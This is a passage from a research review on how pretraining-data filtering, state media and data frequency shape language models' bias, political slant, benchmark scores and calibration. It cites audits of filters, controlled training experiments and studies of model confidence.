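| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as good text | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
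| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as good text | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

For each of the five filters aimed at harmful text, a group of women has the highest removal rate. But these filters remove so little that they barely change the balance between men and women. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after C4's word list, the harshest of the five. The imbalance in the unfiltered sample is far larger than what these filters add, although part of it comes from Wikidata, which has entries for more men than women.

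Part of the gap also comes from filters working as their developers intended. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked the occupations of the people whose mentions the harm filters removed. For Western women, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which is not among the top five in the unfiltered sample. The occupation "model" was similarly overrepresented among post-colonial women.

Quality classifiers remove far more text, and they remove more mentions of men than of women. When the classifier's example of good text is OpenWebText, an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages behind GPT-3's filter, women's share of mentions rises to 24.7%. Harmful content does not explain this, because the same classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones. Relying on a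 quality classifier to remove abuse may therefore make abuse more common in the corpus.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to general words for gender and origin, using four toxicity filters. Its rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they show which filter responds to which group but not how much of a group's text is removed. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of these sentences when they mentioned transgender people and 48.5% when they mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the rates were 61.4% and 47.3%. Hatebase flagged a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender mentions (5.7%) because it includes no slurs aimed at transgender people.

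The choice of filter matters even more for some regions. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans in this set, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1% and a fourth filter, HateBERT, flagged 0.4%. The gap suggests that a word on C4's list recurs in these sentences for some reason unrelated to abuse.

Two linguistics students then decided which of 500 sentences they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters had flagged. One such sentence, flagged only by Dolma's classifier, describes how doctors scrape the skin of a wart to examine it. But all four filters had passed an advertisement for live sex shows that a student wanted removed. The 88.5% is not a general error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues favored sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and two students cannot represent everyone's view of harm.

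### Quality classifiers, wealth and region

Quality classifiers choose pages that resemble a set of examples, so it matters who wrote the examples. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examines the sources behind GPT-3's filter. In OpenWebText, 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sites were large British and American news outlets. Of the Reddit users whose votes selected these pages, 71% were male and 59% were between 18 and 29 in 2016.

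Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Using only school newspapers kept the type of publication roughly constant while the student writers' circumstances varied. The researchers used each school's location to link its newspaper to census data. The filter was more likely to rate newspapers as high quality if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

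In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Each doubling of length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. On these figures, an 800-word election article without such pronouns would score about 58 points above a 200-word restaurant review written in the first person. These features account for about a third of the variation in scores, and none of them measures factual accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with factuality ratings of news sources, standardised test scores and literary awards, and the filter's scores did not align with any of these measures.

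Every school in the study used the same website template and had the means to keep a site running, so the newspapers are not a random sample. Schools without an online newspaper are missing from both the study and the crawl.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters newer than GPT-3's on web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans. Thirteen gave the African American texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which might have been expected to lower those texts' scores. Average scores are an imperfect guide to removals, though, because removals depend on how many of each group's texts fall below the developer's threshold.

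Deas and colleagues labelled 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American Language, compared with 0.01% in DCLM's corpus and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which was made by applying an educational filter to FineWeb. If the sample is representative, the educational filter kept such documents at about one-thirtieth of the rate for documents overall, a far greater reduction than C4's blocklist caused. However, the dialect labels are just as unreliable here, and a filter that looks for school-level teaching material would drop song lyrics and lists of rappers' names regardless of who wrote them.

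Filters meant to keep only English pages can also remove pages written in English. C4 kept only pages rated at least 99% likely to be in English, a far stricter threshold than FineWeb's 65%. Lucy and colleagues' *AboutMe* (2024) studied the effects of such filters using people's descriptions of themselves on their websites. Stranisci and Hardmeier summarise that work as showing that cultural biases in language filters can exclude people who speak non-standard varieties of English.

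Filtering is only part of the reason some regions have little text in a corpus. Dodge and colleagues located the servers of 175,000 pages in C4 and found 51.3% of them in the United States. The number in India was 3.4% of the American figure, and in Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a poor guide to authorship, since many sites rent space abroad, but hosting alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) labels FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart by region and cultural topic. It reports that every combination of region and topic it checked has some text, but that the amount differs between regions by more than a hundredfold. Because it describes the corpora after filtering, it does not show how much of this difference comes from the filters and how much was already on the web.

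The same problem affects dialects. Deas and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of everyday African American speech than to song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are scarce online, so a developer who wanted more of this speech would have to look for new sources as well as change the filter.

### The case for filtering, and for measuring its errors

Developers have good reasons to filter. Luccioni and Viviano, in *What's in the Box?*, found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl, even after filtering. *Towards Safer Pretraining* reports that web-scale corpora also contain misinformation and biased narratives. Leaving such text in can also harm the groups that filters affect most. In Deas and colleagues' study, the version of C4 without the blocklist had a higher proportion of texts that native speakers of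 African American Language considered stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to write. Nait Saada and colleagues confirm that quality filters also improve a model's performance on later tasks.

No filtering threshold avoids all mistakes. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes scoring pretraining documents for harmfulness and removing those above a threshold. Moving the threshold produced different trade-offs between safety and usefulness, partly because the same scientific information can serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. A developer could reasonably argue that unequal removal alone is no reason to stop filtering, since every filter removes some acceptable text.

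But a developer can still measure the mistakes separately for each group and decide which to accept. Suppose, in the example of groups A and B, the developer replaces the word list with a classifier and sets a more lenient threshold for B, so that it removes 2% of B's acceptable pages and half of its harmful ones. This keeps 1,710 more acceptable pages but also lets through 150 more harmful ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful page does. A classifier that uses context better could reduce both kinds of mistake.

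Few developers publish such measurements. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and identified the team behind Dolma as a notable exception, because it tested its toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a word list should also report how often it flags text about different groups, and that developers should consult members of those groups.

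Separate thresholds require a group label for every page, and the dialect model that both C4 studies used is wrong more often than right on the texts where human readers have checked it. Measuring errors requires labels only for a sample, which people can read, but they must agree on what counts as an error. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a text contained features of their dialect, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate for a model to write and −0.02 on whether it reinforced a stereotype. A team that averages such judgements into one error rate for the group hides the disagreement among its members.

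None of these audits measures how removing text affects a model. Dodge and colleagues came closest. They took a model descended from one trained on C4 and asked it questions such as which of two people, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The two patterns match, but Dodge and colleagues point out that they had not shown that one caused the other. Showing that would require comparing models trained on different versions of the corpus.

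## What changes in the model when the corpus changes?

The most direct way to measure the effect of a data choice is to train the same model on two versions of a corpus and compare the results. If nothing else differs between the runs, any difference too large to be chance comes from the data. Such runs are expensive, so researchers mostly do them with small models. For large commercial models, whose training data is usually secret, most of the evidence comes from prompting the finished models.

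### Training the same model on different text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used versions of C4 and of the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, code, academic papers and web pages. Each version changed one thing: the year of the crawl, the strictness of a quality or toxicity filter, or the mix of sources. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way on each test task and scored it on the same questions, so any systematic difference had to come from pretraining.

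Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on quality-filtered text did better on the test tasks, despite seeing less text, but also wrote more toxic text. Models trained with toxic pages removed wrote less toxic text, but they did worse on the tasks and were less able to recognise toxic text written by others, which makes them less useful for moderating a forum. Removing the least toxic pages instead helped with particular tasks.

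Longpre and colleagues' measurements of the two corpora help explain the pattern. The documents that the toxicity classifier scored highest had better quality scores than those it scored lowest, and books were both the most toxic source and a high-quality one. A quality filter therefore does little to remove abuse, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality classifiers kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than other sentences. An audit of a corpus can suggest how a filter will affect a model, but confirming the effect requires training the model. Longpre and colleagues could not predict a filter's effects from the characteristics of the text alone. For example, removing low-quality text did not always improve results on tests made of high-quality text.

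The age of the corpus mattered too. Models did worse on test material from before or after the crawl than on material from the same period, and further training on the task did not close the gap. The gap was larger in the 1.5-billion-parameter models than in the 20-million-parameter ones. A new model may therefore beat an old one on a recent test partly because its corpus dates from the same period as the test.

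Among the sources, books and varied web pages gave the best results on question answering, but they also contributed most to toxic output. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the direction of each effect is more likely to carry over to today's models than its size. As Longpre and colleagues point out, "toxic" and "quality" here mean only that a classifier gave a document a certain score.

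### What toxicity filtering achieves and what it costs

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how much filtering reduces a language model's toxic output. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then again on three versions of C4 without the documents above a given toxicity score. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, came from Perspective, a classifier trained on online comments. For each model, they sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and measured how often at least one scored above 0.5. They also tested an output filter on the model trained on all of C4. The filter drew up to four samples and returned the first that a separate classifier rated harmless, or the least toxic if none passed.

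| Training text | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| All of C4, with filtered output | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

The experiment shows that toxic training text makes a model's output more toxic. It also shows that data filtering is imprecise. The strictest filter discarded 78% of C4, though only 0.6% of the corpus's documents score 0.5 or more, so almost everything it removed was text that Perspective scored as more likely harmless than not. Even then, the model continued toxic prompts with toxic text 41% of the time. Filtering the output worked better and required no retraining.

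Welbl and colleagues also found that their models' loss rose as they reduced toxicity, and that it rose most on text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. The audits of C4 had shown only that filters remove more of such text. Here the same kind of filter left a model less able to predict it, and therefore less likely to write it, even when the text is friendly.

Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic overall. But after strong filtering, they often disagreed when Perspective, the automatic scorer, still rated a continuation as highly toxic. The last reductions in the automatic score may therefore bring little benefit, while the harm to the affected groups continues to grow.

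Welbl and colleagues' results are weak evidence against one reason for leaving some abuse in the corpus, the theory that a model that has learned what abuse looks like is easier to steer away from it later. They applied the same two corrections to filtered and unfiltered models, and neither gave the unfiltered model a clear advantage. One correction, called PPLM, pushes the model's internal state away from whatever a small classifier associates with toxicity. On toxic prompts, it lowered the toxicity rate from 87% to 76% in the unfiltered model and from 41% to 37% in the most heavily filtered one, a similar proportion. The output filter lowered the rate from 87% to 31% in the unfiltered model and from 41% to 8% in the filtered one. The evidence is weak because both methods are old and neither retrains the model, as developers now do in post-training. Longpre and colleagues give a better reason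 for keeping some toxic text, which is that a model needs it to recognise toxicity.

### When a filter changed who appeared in pictures

The clearest public case of a developer finding such a side effect and correcting it in the data is DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022. Before training it, OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company checked the filter by training two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered images and one on the filtered images.

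The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but also fewer images of women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated men almost exclusively. To see whether the filter was responsible, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that the frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

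OpenAI suggested two causes, which probably acted together. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifier may have been biased in what it counted as sexual. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated both explanations. OpenAI had also set the filter's thresholds to catch nearly everything objectionable, accepting many false alarms. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break any rule.

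The results for "a ceo" changed much more than the caption counts alone would have predicted. If the two words had been equally common initially, the filter would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to about 48%. The larger change may have occurred because the filter removed images unevenly across contexts, so that an average over all captions hid large changes in some contexts. But OpenAI does not report how many images it generated for this prompt, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

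The correction used selection weights. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs from an evenly split dataset, and counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real images nobody has a list of all the categories that matter, so OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability P(x) that image x came from the unfiltered set and not the filtered one. It works like a quality classifier for text, with the unfiltered set as the positive examples and the filtered set as the negative ones. If u(x) and f(x) are the image's shares of the two sets, an ideal classifier gives the weight

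w(x) = P(x) / (1 − P(x)) = u(x) / f(x).

An image with P = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, because images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered set.

OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier to weight the images that remained after filtering. A perfect classifier would learn the filter itself and give every remaining image the same weight, because removing the other images increased each one's share of the dataset by the same factor. Equal weights would not correct the imbalance the filter caused. A weak classifier distinguishes only broad categories, such as dogs or women, so it gives more weight to remaining images from the categories that lost the largest share of their images.

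After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their unfiltered levels. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, its output moved much closer to the unfiltered model's on the examples where the bias had appeared. But the method restores the balance of the original dataset, in which chief executives were already mostly men. And like repeating the surviving text, it does not bring back what the filter removed.

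### Adding state-scripted news to a model

Besides filters, a government that controls its country's media also influences a corpus, because it affects what people publish before any crawler collects it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this influence through six studies, five of them about China. One is a training experiment, and the others examine corpora or finished models.

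For the experiment they used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on one of three Chinese collections, with up to 64,000 documents from each:

- news articles that the government had scripted and newspapers had printed;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- ordinary web pages of similar length, from the multilingual corpus CulturaX.

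They then trained every version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each version's answers to 144 political prompts in Chinese with those of a Llama 2 model that had only the instruction training, and judged which were more favourable to the Chinese government. A result of 50% would mean no difference between the two. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

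All three collections pushed the model in the same direction, so part of the rise from 50% to 80% comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. But the scripted articles had a stronger effect than the other collections, including state-controlled news about the same subjects from the same years. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the model trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

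The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, in line with how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed too, but less.

This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, although the experiment differs from ordinary pretraining in ways that probably enlarge the effect. The scripted articles came last in training, and text seen late tends to leave a stronger trace. The model's training also included little other Chinese text to offset them. The researchers updated only a small set of added parameters. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with instructions translated into Chinese. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much.

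### How much state media the corpora contain

Commercial models may change in a similar way, depending on how much of this text is in their training data. Waight and colleagues compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with about 530,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They counted two documents as a match when their shared five-word sequences gave a similarity of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a level at which human readers generally suspected copying.

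A total of 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of those searched, which is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while for football and the weather it was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other sites that had reused the wording, so a blocklist of official addresses would miss most of them. Deduplication would not help much either, because methods like FineWeb's detect pages that share most of their text, and a page can match here after copying only a few paragraphs.

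These shares also show how far the training experiment is from normal conditions. CulturaX contains about 60 other Chinese documents for every matching one. Among documents on a heavily scripted political subject, there may be only three or four others for every match.

The makers of commercial models do not publish their corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models could reproduce the state-coordinated articles. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that are typical of those articles and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Although official language is formulaic, the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the common ones. The models had therefore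 probably been trained on the phrases, from official sites or copies elsewhere, rather than just guessing the endings.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to measure state media across far more countries. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million pages from state outlets in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They count public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, as state media, and label each outlet as independent or state-controlled.

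In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. But state media, controlled and independent together, made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. As a share of all English pages, controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. Most of the recent change thus comes from the disappearance of the independent outlets. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp shift in 2024 to publishers who opted out of web crawling. They applied outlet labels from 2025 to every year; with labels from 2022, the controlled share would have risen from 33% to 82%.

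In smaller languages, state outlets of both kinds can supply a considerable part of everything a model reads.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

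The share is 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, but they count copied wording anywhere, whereas Li and colleagues count pages on the outlets' own sites. If 12% of the copies are on known government or news sites, the copies on those sites make up about 0.2% of CulturaX. The close match is partly luck, since the corpora and the lists of sites differ, but it suggests that counting by web address can miss most copies of scripted text.

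In WorldStateMedia, Li and colleagues tested the articles' influence only on models that looked them up while answering. For training, the shares therefore measure only exposure, not its effect on the model.

### What audits of finished models can show

A model draws more on text in the language of the prompt, so if state-scripted Chinese text influences commercial models, their answers about Chinese politics should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide their original language, and asked nine research assistants to choose the more favourable answer in each pair. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions on other subjects, the latter no different from guessing.

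Four commercial models showed the same pattern when language models judged their answers, and the more capable models showed it more strongly. GPT-4o's Chinese answers were more favourable in 84.0% of comparisons, against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Claude Opus reached 88.2%, against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

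The last study, by Waight and colleagues, extends the comparison to 37 countries. Each country is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so its government's media policy is likely to affect much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. In countries with little press freedom, the national-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In countries with the freest press, the answers differed little, or the national-language ones were slightly less favourable. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese in place of English, but it did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the home country.

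That last check rules out the possibility that some languages produce more positive answers about everything, but other explanations remain. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the rest in wealth, in how much text their languages have online and possibly in how much care developers give those languages in post-training. People may also praise their government because they support it or because they are afraid to criticise it. That fear is arguably part of media control, since censorship changes a corpus by removing text, just as scripting changes it by adding text.

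Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. The argument is fairly strong for China, because the training experiment shows that the text can have this effect and the phrase completions suggest that commercial models were trained on it. For the 37 countries in the last study, which do not include China, the evidence is only a correlation, without matched corpora or training runs to support it. None of the studies shows how large the influence is in a commercial model, which would require retraining that model without the text. The comparison between languages could understate the influence, since the experiment showed that Chinese text also changes answers in English.

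The audited models are also old, as the researchers collected the answers between November 2023 and February 2025 from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude models of that time. They have since repeated the phrase-completion tests, the Chinese-English comparison and the cross-national audit on models that were current when the paper appeared. Those results are on the companion website to Waight and colleagues' article, but the percentages given here all come from the older models. Developers could close the gap between languages by translating every question into English internally, but the researchers note that this would hide the influence without removing it.

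### Filtering Russian text by topic

The Latvian company Tilde has already acted on this concern in training TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company treated Russian text differently from the rest. In all languages, Tilde blocked known disinformation sites and outlets under EU sanctions, which the paper describes as a legal obligation. It still found a good deal of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian pages, so it sorted them into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

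Bergmanis and colleagues base their argument on Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and since late 2022 the law has also restricted what they may say about LGBT subjects. Most Russian-language web text comes from inside Russia, so on these subjects it mainly presents the view the state permits. A model that matches the frequencies in such text would learn to treat the state's position as normal. In the other languages of the corpus, people can publish opposing views. Bergmanis and colleagues also point to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to attract readers. They cite an audit in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses, although a chatbot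 that searches the web can repeat such claims without having trained on them.

The Chinese results give this approach some support. Most of the copied wording was outside official sites, and even unscripted state news made the model more favourable to the government, so blocking a list of web addresses would have left much of that influence in place.

But a topic filter removes pages because of their subject, regardless of what they argue. It deletes a Russian exile's essay against the war along with a ministry's defence of it, and a gay Russian's account of his own life along with an attack on people like him. Critical voices are already rare in this text, and the filter removes the few there are. It also deletes history pages that have nothing to do with current propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues concede that they may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. A model trained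 this way still has to answer questions in Russian about the war, and it will draw on the remaining Russian text and on text in other languages. Its answers may well be more accurate, but they will reflect less of how Russian speakers, including the many who live outside Russia, discuss the subject.

A developer could instead apply OpenAI's correction for images and give extra weight to independent Russian-language writing on the same topics. That would keep the topics in the corpus but change the balance of views on them. Somebody would have to decide which writers are independent, and there may be so little of their text that the model would memorise it if it were repeated.

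Nobody knows which choice works better. Bergmanis and colleagues had a reasonable argument for the filter, based on the source of the text, but did not measure its effect on the model. They could not afford to train a second model without the filter, and they did not test the finished one for political bias, partly because suitable tests do not exist for most of its languages. They warn that it may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

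### Comparing models that differ in many ways

When controlled runs are too expensive, researchers can look for patterns among existing models. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's design and the make-up of its corpus, and trained a statistical model to predict its scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding this information to the number of parameters and training tokens improved the predictions by 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark. Models trained on a larger share of web text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions.

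Web text could plausibly lower the scores, because people repeat misconceptions online and a model learns to match what they write. But the result is much weaker evidence than a controlled run, because the 92 models differ in far more than their share of web text. Developers who used less web text may also have filtered it more strictly, or worked in a later year with better methods, and the effects of those choices could appear in the regression as effects of the smaller share. Models from one developer often share a corpus and a design, so the sample contains fewer than 92 independent observations. A larger share of web text also leaves a smaller share for other sources, so the lower scores could come from having fewer books or academic papers.

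Many developers do not publish the composition of their corpora, so Liu and colleagues estimated it by having the models generate text freely and using another model to classify the results as web text, code, books and so on. Where the corpus was known, their estimates of the share of web text had a correlation of 0.92 with the real share. But the estimates are based on what a model generates, which depends on more than its corpus. TruthfulQA scores also appear to fall and then rise as models grow, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the data from that of model size.

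In Longpre and colleagues' controlled runs, varied web text was among the most useful sources for answering questions. Both results can be true, because a model can learn many facts and many popular errors from the same corpus. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different proportions of web text and give them the same 817 questions to find out whether web text itself lowers truthfulness.

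## How does frequency in the data become confidence in the model?

A base model roughly matches the frequencies in its corpus, so it gives common continuations a high probability. People often call this probability the model's confidence, but researchers use the word for three measurements, and the training data affects each differently.

### Three measures of confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to a specific answer string. This can understate how sure the model is, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives 30% to "Canberra", 25% to "It is Canberra" and 20% to "The capital is Canberra". The most likely string has only 30%, but the three together give Canberra 75%.

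The second measure is agreement across repeated samples. Researchers ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and take the share of the largest group, which here is at least 75%. Nakkiran and colleagues used this kind of measure when they found that base models were calibrated on short answers. In the settings where they expected good calibration, more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, so a model that knows little can still be about as confident as it should be.

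Researchers can also reword the question between samples. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did this with math problems, and accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points in all 15 model settings. The weakest, Qwen3 0.6B, was right 58.3% of the time on the reworded problems, but its most common answer to each problem made up 84.0% of its responses on average. It must often have repeated the same wrong answer, so consistent answers are not proof of accuracy.

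The third measure is the percentage a model states when asked how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average across several sets of questions. On one set, logic problems from a law school admission test, their average accuracy was 58.6%. Answers with higher stated confidence were still more likely to be right. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no such relationship in instruction-tuned models that wrote long answers to scientific questions. Who wrote the answer may also matter. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

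A stated percentage is text, so a model can learn how people usually express certainty without learning when it should be certain. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) counted phrases such as "perhaps" and "I don't know" in the output of small models. A model trained on classical Chinese texts used them in 8.3% of its responses on familiar subjects and only 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what a reader would want. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where hedging is rare, used them in at most 0.7% of responses on either kind of subject. Quality filtering that favours encyclopedic prose may therefore also make a model sound certain.

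Researchers use two numbers to evaluate these measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped by confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.829 and an expected calibration error of 0.255 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on trivia questions. The model's scores ranked its answers well but were poor estimates of the probability that an answer was right, differing from actual accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

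### How closely accuracy follows frequency

Three older studies made frequency a standard explanation for what models get right. Razeghi and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues linked accuracy on factual questions to the number of training documents that support the answer. McCoy and colleagues found the same year that GPT-4 was better at simple tasks, such as decoding a cipher, when the correct output was a probable sentence. The cipher's rules are the same for every sentence, so a system that only applied them would decode probable and improbable sentences equally well.

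Open corpora let researchers count how often a fact appears in a model's training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the FineWeb-Edu documents that contain the answer to each question in two standard sets, then tested nanochat, a small model trained on that corpus. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. It tended to rise with frequency even when the model received outside evidence with the question.

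The relationship between a fact's frequency and a model's recall of it looks closer to a straight line when frequency is on a logarithmic scale. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that an OLMo model recalled it correctly after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. If the line were perfectly straight, going from 10 mentions to 100 would help as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes the recall of scholarly references with an S-shaped curve based on model size and the number of publications on a topic. The number of publications is only a stand-in for training frequency, because the study had no access to the models' corpora.

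Frequency also affects benchmark scores through ordinary vocabulary. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well a corpus matches a benchmark with

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its share in the corpus. The result is the average number of bits per benchmark word, and it is lower when the benchmark's words are common in the corpus. They trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks they compared, the corpora with the better match gave the higher scores. The old C4 corpus beat both newer ones on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, because its vocabulary was closer to the test's or because something else about its text that goes with vocabulary helped.

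To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues ranked DCLM's documents by how much each improved the match with seven benchmarks. They then trained models on the top 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of documents, always for 70 billion tokens. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement, and the correlation across the five versions was −0.997. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend. Developers who choose a filter by its benchmark scores may be choosing partly for vocabulary, and part of the gain may not carry over to other uses.

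Training gradually weakens the link between word frequency and the first measure, string probability. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) tracked a 70-million-parameter model through training and compared its loss on each word in context, known as surprisal, with how rare the word had been in the training data up to that point. The correlation peaked at 0.95 after 268 million tokens and later settled near 0.60. Among fully trained models from the same family, the correlation was weaker in larger models. The test covered only words used metaphorically, but it suggests that a model at first predicts words mostly from their frequency and then learns to use the context.

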